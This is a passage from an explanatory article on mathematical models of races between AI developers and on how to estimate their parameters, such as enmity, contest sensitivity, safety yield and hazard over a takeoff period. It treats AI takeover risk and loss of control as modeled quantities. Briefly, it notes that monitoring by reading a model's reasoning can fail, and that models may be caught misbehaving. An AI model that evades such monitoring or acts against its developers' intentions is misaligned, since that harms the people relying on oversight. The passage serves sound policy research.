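# Estimating the Uncertain Parameters of AI Race Models

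## What AI race models contain and which numbers they need

AI race models are mathematical models of competition between developers of advanced artificial intelligence, who may be companies or states. Each developer wants to win and can move faster by spending less on safety. Researchers solve the model for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own, and then calculate how likely a catastrophe is under those choices. The catastrophe is usually a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it.

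The models borrow from the economics of patent races and political science research on arms races, but add a danger from the technology itself that affects winners and losers alike. The practical question behind them became prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the obvious obstacle to that proposal, which is that a firm may believe a rival will press ahead if it slows down itself.

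How serious the obstacle is, and how much a slowdown would improve safety, depend on quantities such as how much an extra month of safety research reduces the danger. Race models include a symbol for each of these quantities, but modelers usually assume a value or show results for a range of values, because few people have tried to measure them.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

A lot of later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability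 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0. Here η is enmity, which measures how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At η = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The variable s is both the amount of score a team gives up for safety and the probability that its AI is safe. The model therefore assumes that the safety function, which links safety investment to the probability of catastrophe, is a straight line, though many other shapes are possible. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. The maximum µ determines how large that loss is relative to the gap between the weakest and the strongest possible team. At µ = 1 the loss equals the whole gap, and at µ = 10 it is only a tenth of it.

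Suppose first that two teams have µ = 1 and η = 1, and that neither knows any capability, not even its own. Both choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so the team gains εs. The cut also makes its AI less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. A team therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams end at s = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent.

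When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each chooses a safety level of half its capability in equilibrium. A rival with capability y that follows this rule scores y/2. A team with capability x that chooses safety s wins if y/2 is less than x − s, which has probability 2(x − s). Its expected payoff, s × 2(x − s), is largest at s = x/2, so the rule is the best response to a rival that also follows it. Both teams then score half their capability, so the more capable team always wins. The larger of two such random capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 67 percent.

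If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between them. The weaker team can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's. With η = 1, losing is worth nothing to it, so it will do this as long as it has any safety left to give up. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to s = Δ, where the rival would need to drop to zero. The gap averages 1/3, and so does the leader's safety, which makes the probability of disaster 67 percent again.

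For example, if two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the more capable team wins in all three cases, at safety levels of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively.

When µ is low, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(ηn) with no information, 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(ηn − η + 1)] with private information, and 1 − µ/[η(n + 1)] with public information. At higher µ, some teams choose complete safety and the formulas change. Putting in a few values gives the following.

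| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, η = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 2, η = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| n = 2, η = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| n = 5, η = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues emphasized the comparison across columns, which shows that teams are safest when they know nothing. The rows matter at least as much for forecasting. Halving enmity or doubling µ takes the no-information race from even odds of disaster to perfect safety. Halving enmity also makes public information safer than private, while doubling µ makes private information safer. The mathematics is sound, but the model can't give a real-world probability without values for η and µ.

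### Luck in the race

The highest score wins for certain in that model, so a tiny cut in safety can turn a sure loss into a sure win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. Their two competitors are states, and each state's net performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before. But state i now beats state j only with probability

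e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is the constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. Decisiveness is one version of contest sensitivity, which is how strongly a developer's chance of winning depends on being ahead. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. A state that is 0.3 ahead in net performance wins 57 percent of the time at m = 1, 82 percent at m = 5 and almost always at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the older one.

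States are more careful when luck matters more, because cutting corners then does less to improve their chances of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a parameter m that is larger when luck matters less. When states have no information or only private information, they prove that risk rises with m wherever risk is above zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher at very large m than at very small m. In their simulations, it rises steeply and then falls slightly above m = 20.

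Their more surprising result is that publishing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on m. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close have reason to cut safety hard. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private information is the most dangerous case below m = 6 and public information is the most dangerous above it. (The certain-winner formulas give 49 percent for both cases at those values, so the older model provides no reason to prefer either.) A government deciding whether to make AI companies disclose their capabilities would therefore want at least a rough estimate of m.

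Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that m is hard to quantify, and they look for historical evidence of it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the United States spent heavily and continued despite safety worries. This is consistent with a rise in decisiveness, but also with the simpler explanation that the United States had entered the war. Even if decisiveness did rise, this history would show only the direction of the change in m and not its value.

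The evidence about AI from Emery-Xu and colleagues has a similar problem. In a summary of the paper for general readers, they point out that leading AI labs regularly published capability results and kept investing in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's predictions. They explain this by uncertainty about the path of the technology, but low enmity or a belief that the systems of the time were not very dangerous would produce the same behaviour. In the same summary, they warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

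### Whose mistakes count

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers test and deploy systems during the race, so a developer in second place can have an accident too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's choice account for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the remaining 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1. As γ falls, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and takes less care. In the two-team example above, with no information, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 cuts the equilibrium safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when m is high and γ is low, a race can become maximally dangerous while enmity is still low.

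In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) treat the same issue as a choice between two rules. Under the first, every developer in the race has an independent chance of causing a disaster, and under the second, only the winner does. If each of three developers has a 10 percent chance, the total risk is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³) under the first rule and 10 percent under the second, so the same estimate of one developer's safety can imply very different totals.

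Jensen and colleagues also use the usual term "safety tax" for the speed or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. They allow the tax to be zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, since few people would buy a fast but unsafe one. The 2013 model rules this out because any increase in safety lowers a developer's score by the same amount.

### Several firms and limited resources

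In the 2013 model and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor starts with a capability it cannot change. Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays the firm's AGI but lowers the chance that its arrival ends in doom.

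They find that more firms make the race riskier. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more competitors, more of it goes toward speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching it turns negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources for each firm always speed up arrival, but their effect on the danger changes sign at the same critical number, so they can make the race safer when few firms compete.

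Setting the number of racers takes more than counting labs. The result above holds the industry's total resources fixed, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets every added lab bring its own computing power. If each lab also adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs can respond to a new entrant by putting a smaller share of their computing power into research, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan computes. A model user therefore has to specify whether "fewer racers" means that two labs merged or that one closed.

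### Danger that builds up over time

A single probability for the whole race is no help to someone who wants to know what a six-month pause would achieve. That question needs a clock, and more recent models supply one through the hazard: the rate per month at which catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe during that period is

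P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in November only if none has happened before then. The gap grows with the hazard. At 10 percent a month, H is 1.2 and the probability is 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly figures would give an impossible 120 percent.

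Hazard is also the natural scale for describing the effect of safety work. Suppose a measure halves the hazard in every month. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe (H = 1.39) then falls to 50 percent, and a 10 percent probability falls to about 5 percent. The measure is equally effective in both cases, but it lowers the probability by 25 percentage points in the first and about 5 in the second. An expert who estimates that a measure "halves the danger" needs to say whether that means the hazard or the probability, because the two interpretations give very different results when the danger is high.

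Gan applies this to the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, with nothing restraining them, developers take 18 months to get through this period and run a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports results for a 25 percent chance. The timing of the danger matters as well as its total, because Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in roughly the last three months. The hazard is then about 35 percent a month near the end, compared with a little over 2 percent a month before.

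Measuring time in months also changes how the contest is modeled. In Gan's model, each month of lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of its closest rival, multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ is contest sensitivity per month. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55 percent. κ can't be compared directly with the m of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which applies to points of performance, without knowing how many points a month is worth. Gan fitted κ rather than observing it in a market, choosing the value that makes the model reproduce a target in which labs put half their computing power into research.

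The prize, by contrast, can be converted to the 2013 scale. Gan assumes that the winning lab ends up with four times what each loser keeps if there is no catastrophe. That corresponds to a payoff of 1 for winning and 0.25 for losing, or an enmity of 0.75.

A lead can change how dangerous a race is, as well as the odds of winning it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, finds that the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are. When hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the gap is small, the lagging state deploys the technology despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A single estimate of a lead's effect would therefore be misleading without an estimate of hostility.

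Fudenberg and Koh's model is the most fully dynamic. Two firms can change speed at any moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate below their top speed. The hazard is zero until the leading firm passes the threshold, then positive, and it can grow with the firm's distance above it. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, and pacing, in which the leader waits for safety to catch up, is the only one when it is high. In between, both are equilibria, so even perfect estimates of every parameter would not determine which one the firms end up in. If firms can hide their progress for a time, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model thus represents what firms know about each other as a delay, which could be measured in months.

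The table lists the parameters that recur across these models, with examples of the values their authors have used.

| Parameter | Meaning | Unit | Example and its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function | How the probability or rate of catastrophe falls as safety investment rises | Probability, or hazard per month, at each level of compute, staff, money or time | Straight line from certain disaster to none (assumed) |
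| Danger at full speed | Chance of catastrophe when nothing restrains developers | Percent, or cumulative hazard | 75 percent, H = 1.39 (judgment) |
| Safety tax | Speed or performance given up for a safer system | Months of delay, or points of performance | One point of score for complete safety (assumed) |
| Contest sensitivity | How strongly the chance of winning depends on being ahead | Per month, or per point of performance | 0.075 per month (fitted) |
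| Prize and enmity | How much worse it is for a rival to win than to win oneself | Share of the value of winning, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 or 1 (assumed) |
| Lead | Distance ahead of the closest rival | Months, or points of capability | 12 months (illustration) |
| Number of racers | Competitors with a real chance of winning, and whether they split a fixed pool of resources | Count | 2, 3 or 5 (assumed) |
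| What racers know about each other | Whether capabilities are unknown, private or public | Category, or months before progress becomes visible | All three categories compared (assumed) |
| How far danger is shared | How much of the danger comes from developers other than the winner | Share, from 0 to 0.5 with two racers | 0 in the 2013 model (assumed) |

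## Choosing a mathematical form for the effect of safety investment on danger

To estimate how much safety work reduces danger, a modeler must first choose a formula, because the formula determines which parameter to estimate. Armstrong and colleagues used a straight line, and later modelers have used other shapes, with little data to guide the choice.

Suppose an expert believes that one more year of safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. A modeler who uses a straight line records this as a reduction of 2.9 percentage points a month. A modeler who assumes each month of research removes a fixed share of the remaining cumulative hazard records it as 8 percent a month. Neither rate can be used in the other modeler's equations. Although both rates come from the same opinion, they imply different results for a second year of research, which would lower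 the probability to 5 percent on the straight line but only to 17 percent with the fixed share.

The formulas also differ in what counts as safety investment. It can be the amount of computing power a developer spends on safety, the share of its computing power that it spends on safety, or the time that passes before deployment. An estimate made for one of these can't be used directly in a formula built for another.

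### Compute with diminishing returns

Economists describe how inputs turn into outputs with production functions, and Jensen and colleagues use one for safety. In their model, a developer spends an amount of compute Xₚ on performance and an amount Xₛ on safety. Performance is p = B·Xₚ^β, and safety is

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ),

where A and B are productivity constants. The variable s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the probability that the developer causes none is s/(1 + s). At s = 1 the chances are even, and at s = 4 the developer avoids disaster 80 percent of the time.

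The exponent α controls how quickly returns diminish. At α = 0.5, a developer has to quadruple its safety compute to double s. If performance is held fixed, the probability of disaster falls from 50 percent to 33 percent after one quadrupling, 20 percent after two, and 11 percent after three, which takes 64 times the initial safety compute.

The exponent θ measures the safety-performance tradeoff. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster. This matters when compute gets cheaper, because developers then buy more of it for both safety and performance. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of compute. Starting from even odds, the probability of disaster falls to 33 percent if θ is 0, stays at 50 percent if θ is 1, and rises to 67 percent if θ is 2. For identical developers in competition, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of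 compute improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β. A government considering a tax on AI chips would therefore need all three exponents just to know whether the tax would raise or lower safety.

The evidence for β is much better than for the other two. Many experiments have found that the performance of neural networks follows a power law in compute, which is why Jensen and colleagues chose this form. They acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales, and they rely on a few studies in which scores on safety benchmarks also followed power laws. But a benchmark score is very different from the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a modeler would need another function connecting the two before using an exponent from one to estimate the other.

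A related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe starts with the tradeoff between safety and performance, a curve that gives the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, uses it to explain why a safety breakthrough might fail to make anyone safer. The breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is now less dangerous. But a developer can also give up some of the extra safety to build a higher-performing system. This is called risk compensation, and it also happens with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Competition between developers can make it strong enough to cancel the whole safety gain. However, a developer already at its performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive, has no use for extra risk, so safety improvements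 reduce the danger in full.

Risk compensation can bias estimates of the safety function. A race model needs the effect of safety research at a fixed level of performance, because the model calculates how developers respond. Accident records from before and after a real safety improvement already include people's response to it. A modeler who puts an estimate from those records into a race model will therefore subtract the response from the safety benefit twice.

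### A safety threshold that rises over time

Fudenberg and Koh leave safety spending out of their model and let firms choose only how fast to develop. The rising safety threshold in their model could stand for the state of safety research or for how well institutions have prepared. Its speed is g, and a firm's top speed is 1. If D is the distance by which the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, the hazard is

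λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0.

The constant λ₀ allows the hazard to jump when the leader crosses the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and rises with distance at a constant or decreasing rate.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold rises by half a unit a month, and the hazard above it is 2 percent a month plus 1 percentage point for every unit of distance. A firm that starts at the threshold and races for a year ends up 6 units above it, with a hazard of 8 percent a month. If it then pauses, the danger continues for another year until the threshold catches up. Cumulative hazard is 0.6 during the race and 0.6 during the pause, so the probability of catastrophe is about 70 percent. A firm that developed at half speed for the same two years would reach the same capability without any risk, so the racing firm accepted that 70 percent chance to have its capabilities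 up to a year earlier.

That comparison depends on the hazard being exactly zero below the threshold. If AI systems there carried even a modest hazard, slow development would also add risk, because it would mean more months of exposure. The fixed speed g also limits the model's use for policy. The model can represent the benefit of waiting for safety research, but it can't predict what a larger safety budget would achieve without an added equation that makes g depend on money, staff or compute.

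The threshold form does make it clear how precise an estimate has to be. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant, and the profits of two level firms grow by 2 percent with each unit of capability they both gain. Racing then increases their profits by 2 percent a month, and keeping pace with the threshold increases them by 1 percent. Under Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs, both firms do better by pacing forever than by racing forever if the hazard is above the difference, which is 1 percent a month. An analyst who could show that the hazard was somewhere between 3 and 30 percent a month would already have settled that question, despite the huge range. (Pacing would be better for both firms, but as the previous section explained, they might still end up racing.)

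### A learning rate

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets by with a single parameter. The probability that an AI system is safe after τ months of research is

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−aτ),

where a is the learning rate (Tan uses the symbol λ). At an invented rate of 0.05 a month, the system is safe with probability 45 percent after one year, 70 percent after two and 83 percent after three.

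This form assumes that a system deployed with no safety research is certain to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also assumes that enough time makes safety almost certain. Time is the only input, so a year with ten researchers achieves as much as a year with ten thousand. All of the danger comes at deployment rather than during development.

The starting point causes difficulty in practice because developers have already done some safety research, so a user has to estimate two numbers rather than one. For example, if the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without further delay and 40 percent after a year's delay, the learning rate is 0.052 a month, and the research done so far counts as five and a half months of learning.

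Tan's main result concerns the "suicide region", a range of prizes for which a developer deploys an AI system despite expecting a net loss, because its rival would otherwise go first. A catastrophe hurts both equally, so the harm D cancels out when the developer compares leading with following, but the probability π does not. If the loser gets none of the prize and deployment costs I, the developer prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than I/π, but leading has a positive expected value only above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. With I = 1, D = 10 and the learning rate of 0.05, the suicide region runs from 2.2 to 14.4 after one year of research and from 1.4 to 5.7 after two. Learning makes the region much narrower, though it also lowers the prize at which developers start to deploy. Tan makes these comparisons at a given moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later work, so the model does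 not yet show how much learning developers would wait for.

### A stock of safety knowledge

The most detailed form comes from Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which asks whether a regulator can promise limits on both danger and delay. In Gan's model, capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S),

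where Ḟ is the monthly increase in capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

The function h(F) is state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation. It accrues every month because the model keeps having new chances to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F)·Ḟ is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Its total depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

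This distinction determines what a slowdown achieves by itself. Suppose a full-speed takeoff carries a cumulative state hazard of 0.7 and a cumulative step hazard of 0.7, which makes the probability of catastrophe 75 percent. If developers take twice as long over every step but learn nothing about safety in the extra time, state hazard doubles to 1.4, step hazard stays at 0.7, and the probability rises to 88 percent. In this model, extra time reduces the risk only by increasing S in the last factor, e^(−S). Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard at every later level of capability.

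Two more equations describe how capability and knowledge grow:

Ḟ = φ(F)·(xK)^0.5 and Ṡ = σ·y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5·(s/s₀)^0.5.

In the equation for capability, K is total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of capability progress. The function φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff period because more capable models speed up AI research. In the equation for knowledge, s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and s₀ is its usual value of 5 percent. The safety yield σ is the monthly growth in knowledge at that share, and Gan fits it at 0.086. At this yield, one month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and a year adds 1.03 to S and leaves e^(−1.03), or 36 percent.

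The function y(s) is the learning multiplier. The table shows what it implies for a year of research at different safety shares.

| Share of compute for safety | Learning multiplier | Later hazard left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 5% (usual) | 1.00 | 36% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 21% |
| 55% | 2.16 | 11% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 6% |

In the top row, a lab that spends no compute on safety research still removes 40 percent of later hazard in a year. This is because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning comes from studying models the lab has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share raises total learning by only 50 percent. If all learning needed dedicated compute, the same quadrupling would double it. The multiplier therefore includes a strong assumption about how much extra safety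 compute can achieve. It depends on setting both the fraction of learning that needs no dedicated compute and the exponent on the safety share to one half.

Another oddity is that the multiplier depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so after a year 5 percent of it supports four times as many experiments, but the lab in the model learns no faster.

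### Where the yield of 0.086 comes from

Gan says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. The main targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. One proposal is a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors with employee-level access estimate how much risk each company is running, and the government sets a limit. The figures of 18 months and 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff come from an illustration of how such a limit might work. In that illustration, the regime lowers the chance of irreversible AI takeover to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. *How to pace the US frontier* gives these figures "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain.

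The example does not link the 40 percent to a length of delay. Gan links them by treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share and compute stays constant. Developers then follow the path they would have taken at full speed, one year later. The length of the pause matches a separate AI Futures Project estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

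Under this assumption, the yield has to solve

0.00235·(1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386·e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The right-hand side is the cumulative hazard that corresponds to 40 percent. On the left, one term is the cumulative hazard at full speed, 1.386, scaled down by a year of learning. The other is the exposure during the pause, when a model with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month remains in operation. At σ = 0.0861, the first term is 0.493 and the second is 0.018. Waiting adds very little danger here because the first model of the takeoff period is not very dangerous. Leaving out the exposure during the pause lowers the yield only slightly, to 0.083.

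Other choices matter far more, such as how far the regime is assumed to lower the probability. If it lowered the probability to 50 percent instead of 40, the yield without exposure would be 0.058 a month, and at 30 percent it would be 0.113. Lowering this illustrative figure by 20 percentage points almost doubles the yield.

The link to a pause probably also overstates the effect of research. The AI Futures Project expects a safety-case regime not only to allow more time for research but also to give companies reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, pay for expensive monitoring, and withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. If measures like these cut the hazard by a quarter, a year of research would account for only the rest of the fall, and the yield would be 0.059.

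The timing doesn't match either. The example gives the regime an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At exactly that rate, the total risk reaches 40 percent after 17 months, which is close to the length of a takeoff with no delay. Over the 30 months that Gan's version lasts, it would reach 59 percent. The rate is only approximate, but the original numbers don't obviously describe a year's pause.

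The overall level of danger, by contrast, hardly affects the yield. When Gan lowers the full-speed probability to 25 percent, the probability under the regime falls to 10 percent, so cumulative hazard shrinks in the same proportion as before. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on the yield, so it makes sense to ask about the yield separately.

### Four curves through the same two points

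Even if the 75 and 40 percent figures were reliable measurements, they would not determine what happens after a longer delay. The following example fits four curves to them, treating safety investment as months of delay during which safety research continues and ignoring exposure during the delay.

The straight line loses 35 percentage points in the first year and another 35 in the second, which leaves 5 percent.

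If the cumulative hazard H declines exponentially, as in Gan's model, each month removes the same share of what remains. The first year reduces H from 1.386 to 0.511, or 37 percent of its starting value. The second year reduces it by the same proportion, to 0.188, which corresponds to a probability of 17 percent.

Hyperbolic decline describes research in which people solve the easy problems first. After t months, H = 1.386/(1 + bt), and meeting the 40 percent target requires b = 0.143. After 24 months, H is 0.313 and the probability is 27 percent.

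The last curve is an exponential decline in which a quarter of H is irreducible, perhaps because it comes from accidents that research could not prevent. That quarter stays at 0.347. The rest must fall from 1.040 to 0.164 in the first year to reach the target, and it falls to 0.026 in the second. Total H is then 0.373, and the probability is 31 percent.

| Curve | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | Delay needed to reach 10% |
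|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in probability | 75% | 58% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 22 months |
| Exponential decline in H | 75% | 57% | 40% | 17% | 7% | 31 months |
| Hyperbolic decline in H | 75% | 53% | 40% | 27% | 20% | 85 months |
| Exponential, a quarter of H irreducible | 75% | 53% | 40% | 31% | 30% | Never |

During the first year the curves stay within about 5 percentage points of each other, so even very good data on short delays would barely distinguish them. By the end of the second year they are as much as 26 points apart. Suppose a government would accept a second year of delay only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least 20 points. It would accept the delay under the straight line, where the probability falls by 35 points, or exponential decline, where it falls by 23, but not under hyperbolic decline (13 points) or the irreducible quarter (9 points).

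The term "exponential" can be ambiguous. Tan's formula is also exponential, but it applies to the probability of catastrophe instead of cumulative hazard, H. Fitted to the same two points, it gives 21 percent after 24 months, compared with 17 percent for exponential decline in H.

The straight line is the hardest of the four to defend, since it reaches zero in just under 26 months and would then turn negative. The two targets give no reason to prefer any one of the other three. The exponential curve is popular mainly because it is convenient, as a month of research has the same proportional effect whenever it happens. A modeler who has only two judgments should at least run the exponential curve with and without an irreducible part. An interviewer who can ask an expert one more question will learn more by asking how much danger would remain after ten years of research than by asking anything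 about the first six months.

### When safety research also speeds up capability

All four curves assume that safety research does nothing except reduce danger, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. This is partly an enforcement problem, since a company required to spend a minimum on safety could relabel its ordinary research as safety work. The proposed remedy is to make companies publish whatever they do with their safety compute, so that any capability gains would also go to their competitors.

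Genuine safety research can also advance capability. The AI Futures Project models a rule under which companies spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and only 5 percent on capability research. It assumes that the safety compute advances capability as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research would. This spillover of one fifth doubles the effective amount of capability research. If the speed of development grows with the square root of that amount, as Gan assumes, development would be about 40 percent faster than the rule appears to allow.

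Gan uses the same fraction in one version of the model, replacing the research share x with x + 0.2s. A pause then no longer stops capability progress. If a lab moves all of its capability compute into safety, the safety share rises to 55 percent, and the spillover alone advances capability at 46 percent of full speed for the same models and total compute.

Modelers therefore need to estimate the spillover separately from the yield. A test of how much a new technique reduces danger in today's models would not measure how much sooner the next models arrive because of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a regulator loses little by committing to fixed compute shares before it knows how safety research works. The main exception is when safety research also advances capability. Spillovers change how much delay a given rule causes, so a regulator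 that ignores them may not get the slowdown it planned.

### Whether old safety knowledge protects new models

The factor e^(−S) applies to every later model, which implies that a technique developed on the first model of the takeoff period works just as well on the last. This may be too optimistic, because some methods depend on features that later models might not have. For instance, monitoring that relies on reading a model's reasoning stops working if developers switch to models whose reasoning people can't read.

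Gan allows for this by subtracting a loss from the growth of knowledge:

Ṡ = σ·y(s) − d·Ḟ·S.

Knowledge loses value only as models become more capable, so it keeps its value during a pause. At d = 0.69, half of the knowledge a lab has at the start of the takeoff period remains at the end. A year of research at the usual share would then leave 60 percent of the final model's hazard instead of 36 percent.

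The next table compares this loss with other changes to the safety technology. In each case the lab pauses for 12 months at the best date for that case and moves its capability compute into safety research. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent in every case.

| Version of Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe with the pause |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 20% |
| Safety yield half as high | 40% |
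| Safety yield a quarter as high | 54% |
| Half of knowledge survives the takeoff period | 33% |
| A fifth of safety compute advances capability | 26% |
| Learning grows with the amount of safety compute | 7% |

For this policy, the yield is the most important of these unknowns, and the loss of knowledge matters more than the spillover. The last row shows that the choice between the share and the amount of compute changes the result by 13 percentage points.

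Whether knowledge lasts also affects when a pause should happen. The AI Futures Project would save most of the delay for late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a single 12-month pause is at the start, because early knowledge protects everything that follows. The start is still best if the yield triples over the takeoff period. If half of the knowledge is lost but the yield stays constant, the best date moves to month 2, with almost no gain from waiting. Waiting is clearly better only when both changes are combined, which moves the best date to about month 9. The gain is still small if the lab resumes development at its original pace after the pause, with a 27 percent probability of catastrophe compared with 30 percent for pausing at once.

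## Finding out which parameters change the conclusions

Analysts don't have time to measure every parameter in a race model equally well. Sensitivity analysis helps them decide which to measure first by showing how far the result moves when an input changes. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a good model for learning the method, because one short equation explains most of the changes in its results.

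### When a racing lab stops slowing down

In this model, three labs go through the takeoff period, and each chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets its usual 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that spends a smaller share on capability research arrives later, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the fall in cumulative hazard per extra month of delay. When labs spend half of their compute on capability research, V is 8.3 percent a month, so another month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083. V shrinks as labs slow down, because less hazard remains to remove.

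Suppose the three labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. Each lab produces a third of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by only V/3. The delay also lowers the lab's expected payoff in two ways. First, Gan assumes that a payoff loses 0.25 percent of its value for every month it arrives later. Second, the lab becomes less likely to win. A level lab wins with probability 1/3, and a month's delay lowers that by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points at Gan's contest sensitivity κ of 0.075. The winner's prize is worth three times the business that every lab keeps. If that business is worth 1, the lab expects 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, and the lower chance of winning reduces this by 3 × 0.0167 = 0.05, or 2.5 percent.

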